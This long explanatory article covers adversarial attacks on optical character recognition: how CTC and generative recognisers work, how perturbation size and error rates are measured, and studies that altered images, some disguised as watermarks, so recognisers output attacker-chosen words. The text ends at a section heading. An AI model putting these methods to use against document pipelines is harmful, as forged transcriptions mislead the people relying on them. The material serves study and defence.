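# Adversarial attacks on optical character recognition and their effects on language processing

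## How OCR turns an image into text and how its errors are measured

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text, such as a scanned letter or a photographed number plate, into a string of characters that other programs can search and process. Archives use it to make old newspapers searchable, and businesses use it for data entry. Language software also uses it as a first step in classifying documents, translating them or answering questions about them.

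Modern OCR systems rely on neural networks, and a change to an image that a person would hardly notice can completely change what these networks output. An adversarial image is one deliberately altered so that a model misreads it while a person reads it as before. Researchers first studied such images in programs that name the object in a photograph. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, extended the attack to OCR engines that read a whole line at a time, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. The resulting text errors can spread to later programs, because these usually receive the text without the image.

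### From page to text

A conventional OCR system works in steps. Layout analysis first locates the blocks of text on the page and separates them from pictures and margins. Many systems also straighten a crooked scan at this point. A segmentation step then cuts each block into images of single lines. The system scales each line image to a standard size and normalises its pixel values so that it resembles the images in the training data. PP-OCRv6, which Baidu's PaddlePaddle team published in June 2026, scales each line to a height of 48 pixels. Some systems also binarise the page, turning every pixel black or white, which can erase a faint alteration.

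Next, the recogniser maps an image of text to characters. It outputs a table of probabilities, which a decoding step turns into one string. The system then joins the lines in reading order and passes the text on.

Mistakes in the early steps reach the final text even if the recogniser works perfectly. When layout analysis misses the gap between two columns, for example, the output mixes sentences from both. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026) ran the free OCR engine Tesseract inside a document converter on Spanish works of history. The combination got 95.4% of characters right on clean single-column scans and 84.7% on multi-column pages, though each group held only three documents.

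Even without an attack, a recogniser's output can change with the width of the margin around a line of text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PP-OCRv6*, cropped the same lines with progressively wider margins and counted how often the recogniser returned identical text for every crop. The largest of their three models did so for 75% of the samples, and the server version of its predecessor did so for 55%.

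A small OCR error can cause a system that uses the text to give a false answer. Gómez Rey and colleagues describe a question-answering system that searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model. When asked which Visigothic king Witérico deposed, the system answered "Liuva 11" instead of "Liuva II" because the OCR engine had misread the Roman numeral as an Arabic one.

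### Four kinds of recogniser

The oldest design classifies one character at a time. The program cuts a line of text into boxes that each hold a single character, measures features that an engineer chose by hand (straight strokes, closed loops, crossings), and gives the measurements to a simple classifier, such as one that finds the most similar characters in its training set. Early versions of Tesseract worked this way. The design depends heavily on accurate cuts, because if two letters touch and end up in the same box, the classifier has little chance of getting either right.

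Line recognisers read a whole line of text without first cutting it into characters. A neural network takes in the image of the line and outputs probabilities for each narrow slice of its width. The network is trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which the next part explains. In the version of Tesseract that Song and Shmatikov attacked, a layer that detects small local patterns feeds four layers of long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of network that carries information along a sequence. Because of the LSTM layers, how a letter is read depends on its neighbours as well as its own shape. EasyOCR, another free engine, also combines LSTM layers with CTC. PP-OCRv6 has a newer internal design, but its final output still comes from CTC alone. Its largest version has only 34.5 million parameters.

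Encoder-decoder transformers write the text step by step. A transformer is a neural network in which every part of the input can draw on every other part. Li, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *TrOCR*, built a recogniser from two of them, one for the image and one for the text. TrOCR resizes a line image to 384 by 384 pixels and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16, which makes 576 patches. The encoder turns the patches into vectors. The decoder then picks one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word, from a vocabulary that *Evaluation of Ensemble Learning Techniques for handwritten OCR Improvement* (2025) puts at 50,265 entries. For an image $x$ and a text of $K$ tokens, the probability of the text is

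$$p(t \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}, x).$$

The decoder chooses each token based on the image and the tokens it has already produced, so one wrong token can affect all the later ones.

Vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text together, apply the same step-by-step writing to a whole page. A single model can do layout analysis, line finding and recognition, turning a page image into structured text with headings and tables. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page of thousands of text tokens into hundreds of visual tokens before it starts to write.

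TrOCR and the vision-language models are generative OCR models, which write a transcription token by token and can produce fluent text that is not on the page. Zhang and colleagues found no such invented text in 93.2% of the outputs of their largest CTC model, compared with 85.0% for the best of the four vision-language models they tested. They attribute the gap to CTC's closer tie to the image. However, both the benchmark and the winning model are Baidu's own.

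Line recognisers, encoder-decoder transformers and vision-language models are all in common use in 2026 and have largely replaced character-by-character classifiers. Gómez Rey and colleagues call Tesseract the most widely deployed open-source engine. *FinixDoc* (2026) describes PaddleOCR, the family to which PP-OCRv6 belongs, as a core component of many production systems. The best evidence that TrOCR is still used is a download count, although such counts include automated downloads. An August 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *trocr-large-handwritten* page showed 182,260 downloads in a month. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) compares Tesseract with several vision-language models and with the paid services of Google, Microsoft and Datalab, as options that an archive might reasonably consider today.

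Neither pipelines nor single models that read the whole page have proved clearly better. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the top three systems on OmniDocBench v1.6, a widely used test of document conversion, all split the page into regions first, but it reports a higher score, 96.58, for its own single model. Although this score comes from the model's developer, it suggests that the two approaches are now close in accuracy.

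### How CTC works

A line recogniser is trained on images of lines paired with their text, with no marks showing where each character begins and ends. The network also produces more outputs than there are characters. Tesseract's network outputs one vector of probabilities for every three pixels of width, so a line 900 pixels wide yields 300 vectors for perhaps 60 characters.

CTC deals with this by adding a "blank" symbol to the alphabet and accepting every labelling of the positions that collapses to the right string. To collapse a labelling, merge each run of identical symbols into one and then delete the blanks. Take the alignment

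[c, a, a, blank, t, t].

Merging the runs gives [c, a, blank, t], and deleting the blank leaves "cat". The alignment [blank, c, a, t, t, t] also collapses to "cat", as do 84 six-position alignments in total. A double letter needs a blank between the two copies, because [b, o, o, k] collapses to "bok". Adding the blank, as in [b, o, blank, o, k], gives "book".

The likelihood of a string $t$ given a line image $x$ is the sum over all its alignments:

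$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A(t)} \; \prod_{i=1}^{M} y^{i}_{a^{i}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of positions, $A(t)$ is the set of alignments of length $M$ that collapse to $t$, and $y^{i}_{a^{i}}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the symbol $a^{i}$ at position $i$. The product is the probability of a single alignment. The training loss is $L_{\text{CTC}} = -\log p(t \mid x)$, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to the correct text.

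The trained system must output one string for each new image. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable symbol at each position and collapses the result, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose there are two positions, each with probability 0.6 for blank and 0.4 for the letter "a". Greedy decoding picks blank twice and outputs an empty string, which has probability 0.36. The string "a" is more probable, at 0.64, because three alignments collapse to it ([a, a], [a, blank] and [blank, a]). Tesseract instead uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable alignments at each position and adds the probabilities of those that collapse to the same text.

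The CTC loss is useful to an attacker because its gradient with respect to the image can be computed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters to adjust them so that the correct text becomes more likely. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient with respect to the image to adjust the pixels so that a different text becomes more likely.

### What an adversarial image is

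Let $f$ be the recogniser, $x$ the original image, $t$ its true text and $x'$ the altered image. Let $L$ be the loss and $D(x, x')$ a measure of how far apart the two images are. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong output. It is the problem

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \varepsilon,$$

that is, make the true text as unlikely as possible without moving further than $\varepsilon$ from the original. A targeted attack aims at one chosen string $t'$:

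$$\min_{x'} \; L(f(x'), t') \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

If the image shows "pay 500 now", an untargeted attack succeeds when the recogniser outputs anything else, including nonsense. A targeted attack with the goal "pay 800 now" succeeds only if the recogniser outputs exactly that string.

Targeted attacks on OCR are harder than targeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers, which output a single label for the attacker to change. A recogniser outputs a string of variable length, so the attacker has to get the length and every character right, including the characters that should stay the same. Untargeted attacks are easier, but Song and Shmatikov point out that they tend to produce gibberish, which a human reader would notice. Song and Shmatikov therefore concentrated on targeted attacks.

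In practice attackers often replace the hard limit $\varepsilon$ with a penalty. Song and Shmatikov minimise

$$c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'), t') + \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2$$

while they keep every pixel within its valid range. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between reaching the target and leaving the image alone.

How an attacker solves these problems depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. Song and Shmatikov assume knowledge of the entire chain, including the preprocessing and the decoding method, which is realistic for Tesseract because its code and trained model are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish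 two common ways around the missing gradient. The attacker can compute the gradient on a substitute model and hope that the result also works on the real one, or can send many slightly different images to the real model and estimate the gradient from its outputs.

Black-box attackers also differ in how much information they get from a model. Some models return a confidence score with each answer, and the attacker can use small changes in the score to see whether a change to the image helped. A classifier that returns only a label provides less information. Sun and colleagues work with the least informative case for OCR, in which the model returns only the transcription. Many small changes to the image leave the transcription the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them about how to change the image next.

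### Norms as stand-ins for visibility

The definition above leaves open how to measure $D$. The condition that an attacker actually cares about is that a person should not notice the change, and no formula captures this exactly, so researchers use a norm of the perturbation, the pixel-by-pixel difference $\delta = x' - x$. Two norms are common:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$$

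The L2 norm adds up the squared changes over all pixels. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Beerens and Higham call such norms "proxies for the visibility of the attack".

Two changes to an image can have almost the same L2 norm but very different L-infinity norms. In a line image of 48 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, changing every pixel by 8/255, the main limit in Sun and colleagues' experiments, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 6.9. Turning 47 white pixels black gives almost the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm of 1. The first change adds a faint grain to the whole image, while the second adds a black dot roughly the size of a full stop if the pixels lie together.

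Neither norm tracks human vision well. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight shift or rotation, which people barely see but which produces a large distance. Moving a printed line one pixel to the right changes the pixels along the edge of every letter, but no reader would notice. A change with a small L2 norm can also mislead a person, as when a few dark pixels close the gaps in a "3" and make it look like an "8". Because a person misreads it too, the image no longer fits the definition of an adversarial image. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in such a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

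Another approach is to ask people how visible the changes are. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) argue that such norms do not correlate with human judgement. They collected viewers' ratings of adversarial images to test fifteen alternatives. However, their images came from attacks on object classifiers, and a smudge may well stand out more on white paper than on a photograph of grass. Sun and colleagues, who work with document pages, acknowledge that their norm limit cannot replace a study with human readers.

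Sun and colleagues save each altered page as a JPEG before the model receives it, and the compression can push individual pixels beyond the limit set for the attack. A reported norm is therefore only meaningful if the researchers state at what stage they measured it.

### Character and word error rates

The standard measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER). Count the smallest number of single-character substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ that turn the output into the true text, and divide by the number of characters $N$ in the true text:

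$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula but counts words instead of characters. For example, the line "pay 500 now" has 11 characters, including the two spaces, and three words.

| OCR output | Character edits | CER | Word edits | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay 800 now | 1 | 9.1% | 1 | 33% |
| pay 500 n0w | 1 | 9.1% | 1 | 33% |
| pay 50 0 now | 1 | 9.1% | 2 | 67% |
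| pay 500 now pay 500 now pay 500 now | 24 | 218% | 6 | 200% |

The first two outputs have the same scores, although only "pay 800 now" would lead to the wrong payment. In the third, a stray space counts as one character edit but two word edits, because it changes "500" to "50" and adds an extra word.

The last output shows that CER can exceed 1, because the number of insertions is unlimited while the denominator, the length of the true text, is fixed. The output contains every correct character, but its CER is 218% because repairing it takes 24 deletions. Some researchers report accuracy as 1 minus CER, which can be negative. In tests by Gómez Rey and colleagues, one vision-language model inserted so much text when reading low-quality scans that its accuracy was −153.6%.

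A few pages with very high error rates can also distort an average. In the comparison by Alsubhi and colleagues, the vision-language model PaddleOCR-VL had a median CER of 0.124 over the test pages but a mean of 0.634. Five pages with a CER above 1 caused most of the difference, and capping each page's CER at 1 lowered the mean to 0.260. The figures imply an average CER of roughly 25 on those five pages. An untargeted attack that makes a generative model repeat text in a loop can raise the mean in the same way, so a high mean CER after an attack does not necessarily mean that most images were badly misread.

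*GutenOCR* (2026) avoids the problem by dividing by the length of the longer string, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The tripled line above would then score 24/35, or 69%. This makes averages steadier, but the results can't be compared with ordinary CER.

Differences in how studies measure errors also make their results harder to compare. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) notes that evaluation tools treat special characters differently, and that some researchers lower their error rates by leaving out punctuation and line breaks. In an example from *Early evidence of how LLMs outperform traditional systems on OCR/HTR tasks* (2025), two stray spaces around an otherwise perfect line give a CER of 2/35, or 5.7%. The text treated as correct may also contain errors. Alsubhi and colleagues had no human transcription for most of their pages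 and used a Google model's output instead, so their rates measure agreement with that model.

As a rough guide, *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) cites a review of Australian newspaper digitisation that rated a CER of 1–2% as good, 2–10% as average and above 10% as poor. These bands describe accidental errors spread over many pages and are of little use for judging a targeted attack. An attacker who changes one digit on a page of 2,000 characters adds 0.05 percentage points to its CER. Beerens and Higham therefore report CER only for their untargeted attacks. For targeted ones, they report the success rate, which is the share of images for which the recogniser outputs exactly the string the attacker chose.

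## Full-access experiments on recognisers that read a line at once

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers altered images of text to attack four CTC-trained line recognisers to which they had full access, and got their chosen output from most of them. Those versions are now old, but attackers can use the same method on any recogniser whose gradients they can compute, so the main question for 2026 is how well newer designs resist it.

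### The first targeted attack

Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract 4.00 alpha, an early release of the version that reads whole lines with a neural network. They loaded Tesseract's published parameters into their own copy of the network and used the copy to make adversarial images. They then tested whether the real Tesseract program output the target text when given those images.

Their objective is the squared L2 distance from the original image plus $c$ times the CTC loss for the target string. In their tests on single words, $c$ was 20. Raising the target's probability from 10% to 90% lowers the CTC loss by about 2.2 and the weighted loss by about 44. The image with the 90% chance therefore has a lower objective unless its squared distance is more than 44 higher. If $c$ is too small, minimising the objective leaves the image almost unchanged, and the recognised text stays the same. Setting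 $c$ too large adds more noise than the attack needs, which matters with Tesseract because it returns no text at all for an image that is too noisy.

Every pixel also has to stay within the range that the network accepts, which for Tesseract runs from −1 to 1. An ordinary gradient step could push a pixel past either end. Song and Shmatikov avoid this by writing the image in terms of a new variable $\omega$ that can take any value:

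$$x' = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2}\tanh(\omega) + \frac{x_{\max} + x_{\min}}{2}$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every choice of $\omega$ gives a valid image. For Tesseract the formula reduces to $x' = \tanh(\omega)$. (The version printed in the paper has an extra division by two, probably a misprint, which would confine the pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5.) The program starts from the original image and takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent on $\omega$. Each step runs the network, computes both parts of the objective and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers their sum.

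### Why the same change fails in another word

A targeted attack has to get every character right. This is harder with line recognisers because the way they read a letter depends on its neighbours, so an attacker can't work out once how to turn an "i" into an "e" and reuse the result everywhere.

Song and Shmatikov give the example of "include", which becomes "exclude" if the recogniser reads "in" as "ex". The same pixel changes applied to the "in" of "internally" may not produce "externally". They found that pasting adversarial images of single letters into a line did not work. Even an adversarial image of a whole word can't be reused in another document, because the surrounding words are different, so the attacker has to run the optimisation again for every new line.

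Two other features of Tesseract made the attack harder. Its network chooses among 110 characters, compared with 26 in the speech recognisers that other researchers were then attacking, and a larger alphabet leaves more ways to miss the target. Tesseract also tolerated very little noise, rejecting one altered image of the word "implicitly" at an L2 distance of only 2.34, less than the average for any font Song and Shmatikov tested. They therefore limited themselves to targets that look somewhat like the original word, whereas attackers of speech recognisers could choose any sentence.

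### Results on single words and emails

For the word tests, Song and Shmatikov took 120 pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that records relations between words. Both words in a pair had to be the same part of speech and close in spelling, with at most two character edits between them for words of up to five letters, three for words of six to nine letters and four for longer words. The pairs included "hire" and "fire", "ascend" and "descend", and "presence" and "absence". They rendered each word in four font families with four styles each and set its antonym as the target.

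The table gives the percentage of altered images that Tesseract read as the antonym.

| Font | Regular | Bold | Italic | Bold italic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 94.2 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Courier | 79.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Georgia | 91.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Times New Roman | 88.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 |

Tesseract read at least 96.7% of the unaltered words correctly in every style, so its ordinary mistakes explain very little of this. It rejected at most one altered image in each style for being too noisy.

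The average L2 distance ranged from 2.73 to 3.36, depending on the style. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so turning one black pixel white is a distance of 2, and a distance of 3 is equivalent to fully reversing between two and three pixels. The attack spreads this change over many pixels as faint grey marks.

To change words in a document, Song and Shmatikov render the text as a clean image, find the lines that contain those words, and replace each of these lines with an adversarial version. The attack works only if Tesseract misreads the chosen words and still reads the rest of the line correctly.

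Song and Shmatikov tried this method on Hillary Clinton's published emails. Of the 7,945 emails, 2,207 contained at least one word from the antonym list, with about three such words each. That figure counts emails that offered an opportunity for the attack, not emails successfully altered. They show two altered emails and give no success rate for the collection. In one, Tesseract output "Thursday, May 21" for "Tuesday, May 19", "50 minutes" for "5 minutes" and "Jerry" for "Terry". In the other, it swapped "increase" and "decrease" in a statement about NATO forces. Song and Shmatikov also used the method to mislead programs that classify text, and to corrupt the training data of one of them.

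The images of words and emails were made directly from digital text, with no dust, skew or blur. This makes the attack easier, because Tesseract rejects noisy images and a real scan would already contain some noise before the attack added more. The results therefore show that a very small change is enough on a perfect image, but they are weaker evidence of how often the attack would work on the scanned paper that OCR systems usually process.

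### Setting the balance automatically

The weight between the two parts of the objective has to suit the image, and finding a good value by trial and error takes time. In *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) developed a way to adjust the weight during the attack. They attacked a convolutional recurrent neural network (CRNN) that reads scene text, meaning words in photographs of shop signs, posters and similar objects. The CRNN is built much like Tesseract's network and is also trained with CTC.

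They first measured how much the weight in their basic attack matters. The attack resembles Song and Shmatikov's on Tesseract, but it multiplies the distance by a weight $\lambda$ instead of multiplying the loss by $c$, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps the image closer to the original but makes success less likely. The table shows results for ICDAR 2013, one of their three collections of word images, with distances and iterations averaged over successful attacks only.

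| Method | Success | L2 distance | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.57 | 1,622 |
| Fixed $\lambda$ = 1 | 88.6% | 1.75 | 527 |
| Fixed $\lambda$ = 10 | 53.4% | 0.44 | 180 |
| Search over 3 values of $\lambda$ | 100% | 1.64 | 1,532 |
| Search over 10 values of $\lambda$ | 100% | 1.58 | 2,139 |
| Adaptive attack | 100% | 2.15 | 480 |

No fixed value did well on all three measures. Trying several values for each image solved the problem, but it took many more iterations.

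The adaptive attack treats the weights as unknowns and optimises them together with the pixels. Yuan and colleagues borrowed the idea from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once and has to balance their losses. They assume that the original image equals the altered one plus random noise, and they treat the recogniser's output as uncertain too. Each part of the objective gets a weight that falls as its assumed uncertainty rises. If $D$ is the squared distance, $T$ the number of positions in the network's output, $u$ the weight on the distance and $v$ the weight on the CTC loss, they in effect minimise

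$$u D + v\,(L_{\text{CTC}} + 1) - \log u - T \log v.$$

The logarithms penalise small weights. Without them, the program could bring the sum close to zero by shrinking both weights, without improving the image. For a given image, setting the derivatives to zero gives the best weights, $u = 1/D$ and $v = T/(L_{\text{CTC}} + 1)$. Each part of the objective therefore gains weight as it shrinks, which keeps the program from worsening one part to improve the other.

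The derivation relies on a rough approximation that only a few alignments of the target string have a meaningful probability. A string usually has many alignments, but Yuan and colleagues used just two in their experiments. The attack still reached the target for every image in two of the collections and for 99.96% in the third. It needed roughly one-sixth to one-third as many iterations as a search over three values of $\lambda$, but its perturbation was 8% to 33% larger, depending on the collection.

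Yuan and colleagues chose a common word of the same length as each target, whether or not the two looked similar. In one example the recogniser read "IMPORTED" as "BUSINESS". This suggests that the earlier attack needed similar-looking words partly because Tesseract tolerates little noise, and not because of CTC itself. Words in photographs vary much more in colour, lighting and background than printed lines do, so a recogniser for scene text has to accept images that Tesseract might reject.

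They also looked at what happens inside the recogniser during an attack. They joined handwritten digits into short strings, trained a recogniser on them and made 100 adversarial images for each of four operations: inserting a digit, inserting a copy of an adjacent digit, replacing a digit and deleting one. In most cases the alignment settled within 100 iterations, and it changed only near the digit under attack. The remaining iterations mainly made the perturbation fainter. Partway through, the perturbation often resembled the target digit, but by the end it was an abstract pattern that people could not recognise.

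This is compatible with the finding that perturbations depend on context. The network uses neighbouring characters to identify each character, so a perturbation made for one set of neighbours can fail beside another. An attacker who knows the neighbours can still confine most of the change to a small area.

### Hiding the change in a watermark

The texture of a photograph can hide faint noise, but any grey mark stands out on the plain white background of most documents. Lu Chen and Wei Xu tried to solve this by making the perturbation look like a watermark, the pale word or logo behind the text of many documents, which readers expect and tend to ignore.

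Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, attacked a Chinese recogniser trained with CTC by changing only the pixels inside a watermark. Their mask $\Omega$ is 1 for each pixel inside the watermark and 0 for each pixel outside it. At every step the program multiplies the proposed change by the mask, which leaves the pixels outside the watermark unchanged. No pixel could change by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about six times the 8/255 that Sun and colleagues later used as their main limit.

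Chen and Xu chose 158 sentences from the *People's Daily* in which replacing one character with a similar-looking one of opposite meaning left the grammar intact. Without a mask, the attack produced the target sentence for 92.4% of the images. With a watermark in the centre of each image, the rate fell to 60.8%, which they attributed mainly to the watermark's fixed position, since it did not always cover the character under attack. A mask that followed the edges of the characters avoided this problem and reached 87.3%. Its marks made the text look slightly bold, like a printing defect.

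The successor to this attack, *FAWA* ("fast adversarial watermark attack"; Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020), chooses the position of the watermark for each image. It first runs an ordinary attack and finds the largest area that attack changes, which nearly always lies over the text to be altered. It then places a grey watermark there and starts again, changing only the pixels inside the watermark. To keep the text readable, it applies the grey only between and around the letters and leaves the letters black.

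The watermark can also be in colour. OCR programs usually convert a colour image to grey before reading it, and many colours turn into the same grey. After the attack has found the grey value for a pixel, Chen and colleagues fix the red and blue components and calculate the green that gives this value. A person sees black text over a coloured mark, while the recogniser receives the same grey image as before.

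Chen and colleagues attacked Calamari-OCR, an open-source line recogniser, with 1,092 images of words, 1,479 of sentences and 97 of paragraphs, all showing text from film reviews in five fonts. Calamari read all of the original images correctly. After the attack, it output the target text for all of them, with or without a watermark. They report that adding the watermark reduced the perturbation by 60% and the number of iterations by 78% on average.

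Those two averages come from tests in which they changed a single letter. When they replaced a whole word with a random word of the same length, the reductions were 56% and 50%. In the single-letter tests, the watermark reduced the perturbation by about 73% for a method that takes steps of limited size along the gradient, but by about 44% for the method that Song and Shmatikov used.

The grey background helps the attack because it lowers the contrast between the letters and the paper. To make Calamari read "parts" as "ports" on a white background, the attack has to lighten some of the black "a" and darken the white around it. On grey, both changes can be smaller. In this example, a uniformly grey background reduced the perturbation by 72% and a watermark by 55%.

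However, the reported reductions in perturbation almost certainly leave out the watermark itself. Chen and colleagues measure perturbation as the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The grey of their watermark differs from white by about 81 on this scale, so a watermark covering only 1% of an image would produce an MSE of about 66, more than any value they report for the watermark attack in their main tests on English text. They must therefore have compared the final image with one that already had a watermark. A reader who compared it with the original white page would see a much larger change than the ordinary attack makes, although the watermark makes that change look normal.

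Even before the attack, the plain watermark reduced Calamari's accuracy from 100% to between 53% and 77% for four of the fonts, and to 6.6% for Courier. Chen and Xu had also found that a plain watermark caused errors in 37.9% of their images. An attacker who only wants to spoil the output may therefore not need an optimised perturbation. Optimisation matters for producing a particular text. By setting the true text as the target, Chen and colleagues also used it to restore Calamari's accuracy on watermarked words to 100%, in an average of five iterations or fewer for each font.

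### Harder and easier targets

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of single-letter change. For replacements, they chose similar and dissimilar letters based on the recogniser's output. Replacing "t" with "f", for instance, is easier than replacing it with "j". The table shows the average MSE the gradient-based attack required in the fonts with the lowest and highest values.

| Font and attack | Similar letter | Random letter | Dissimilar letter | Extra letter | Deleted letter |
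|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, ordinary | 10.5 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| Courier, watermark | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Arial, ordinary | 29.8 | 36.7 | 42.5 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| Arial, watermark | 9.4 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

Deleting a letter took the least change in both fonts, because the network tends to assign a blank to the position of an unclear letter, and CTC decoding removes blanks. An attack can therefore delete a letter just by making it hard to read, but to replace one it must also add evidence for a particular new letter. Replacing whole words was harder still. In Arial, replacing a word with a random one took an MSE of 133.9 without a watermark and 44.6 with one.

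Courier was the easiest font for Chen and colleagues to attack, which they attribute to its thin strokes. Bold Courier needed about twice as much change as regular Courier. In Song and Shmatikov's attack on Tesseract, by contrast, regular Courier had the lowest success rate of all 16 styles. The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues continued until every attack succeeded and then measured the perturbation, while Song and Shmatikov used the same settings for every word and counted the successes. Regular Courier also had the smallest average L2 distance of any style in Song and Shmatikov's study, 2.73 across successful and unsuccessful images, so thin strokes may have kept the perturbation small in both studies. The studies also used different recognisers and targets, so neither can show that a particular font is safer in general.

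The position of the change mattered more than the font. Chen and colleagues also tested moving the watermark about 10 pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the letter they wanted to replace. The attack could still succeed because the recogniser uses neighbouring letters as context, but it needed about 18 times the perturbation and 34 times as many iterations. The success rate fell to 83% for Courier and to between 36% and 45% for the other fonts.

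### Recent tests

In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) used the watermark attack to evaluate a defence. Before adding the defence, they attacked three line recognisers trained with CTC. The attack produced the target text for 100% of the images with CRNN, 99.8% with Rosetta and 98.9% with STAR-Net.

The experiment is recent, but the recognisers it tested date from 2016 to 2018. Kumar and colleagues also used only images of single words containing upper- and lower-case letters, so they did not test the digits in dates and payments. CRNN is still in use, however. *Generalization of Text Line Segmentation for HTR in Historical Documents* (2026), for example, uses a CRNN to read handwriting. The weakness that researchers found in 2018 is still relevant to such systems.

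Tesseract and EasyOCR are also vulnerable to large image changes made without access to their parameters. In *AIRRI* (2026), an untargeted attack that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised the CER to about 49% for Tesseract and 50% for EasyOCR on one set of documents.

The evidence for the newest line recognisers is less direct. PP-OCRv6 still relies on CTC, so someone who has its parameters can run the same kind of attack, and there is no obvious reason the attack would fail. The model's newer design could require larger perturbations, but only testing it would show how visible they would have to be.

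### From full access to a real attack

For most of the images tested in these experiments, a small or well-disguised change could make the line recogniser output text chosen by the attacker. An outsider might not be able to find such a change, because the researchers used information that the operator of an OCR system might keep private.

Chen and Xu argue that full access is a realistic assumption because many OCR products build on similar open-source models. Their argument is most convincing when an organisation runs an unmodified copy of Tesseract or Calamari, because an attacker can download the same program, prepare an image on their own computer and check that it works before sending it.

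The argument is weaker for a service that has retrained its model or prepares images in its own way. The perturbation is fitted to one set of parameters and one sequence of processing steps, and Song and Shmatikov found that their images did not fool other OCR systems. Sun and colleagues note that the earlier attacks on OCR relied on the model's gradient, which an outsider can't compute without the model. In their pilot on DeepSeek-OCR, they could see only the transcription and failed to make the model output a chosen text. But DeepSeek-OCR is a vision-language model, so this result doesn't show what an outsider could do to a line recogniser.

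## Full-access experiments on recognisers that write text step by step

A generative OCR model generates each token partly from those it has already written, so one altered token can change everything after it. This helps an attacker who only wants to spoil the output, but it can hinder one who wants a particular text, because a decoder trained on ordinary language gives little probability to strings that people rarely write. With full access to such models, researchers have ruined transcriptions easily, but their success at producing a chosen text has ranged from about a quarter of the images to nearly all of them.

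### How one token affects the next

A CTC recogniser calculates the probabilities for every position from the image alone. If a perturbation turns a "t" into a "w", the other letters stay the same unless the changed pixels also affect the probabilities at those letters' positions.

A generative model, by contrast, chooses each word as a continuation of what it has already written. Suppose it is reading "A robot may not injure a human being" and a perturbation makes it write "now" instead of "not". The word "injure" still fits after "A robot may now", so the rest of the line will probably be read correctly. If the wrong word fits less well with the rest of the line, the decoder may continue with a different sentence.

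The language patterns the decoder learned in training also affect which errors are easy to cause. "Not" and "now" look alike and both make sense after "A robot may", so a small change to the image can be enough to swap them. Making the model output "nqt" would probably take a larger change, because that string is rare in the training text. When the image is hard to read, the decoder can still produce ordinary words, and its mistakes are then harder to spot than a CTC recogniser's gibberish.

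The simplest way to attack such a model is to reuse its training loss. For a target text of $K$ tokens and an altered image $x'$, this is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(t'_k \mid t'_1, \dots, t'_{k-1}, x').$$

Each term is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens, which is called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues from its own tokens, so if its first token differs from the target, the high probabilities the attack achieved for the later target tokens may no longer apply.

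If the loss summed over the target tokens is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, every target token has a probability above one half, so a decoder that always picks the most probable token must write the target. A low average loss does not guarantee this, because a ten-token target with an average loss of 0.3 could consist of nine almost certain tokens and one with a probability of only 5%.

### Words written one character at a time

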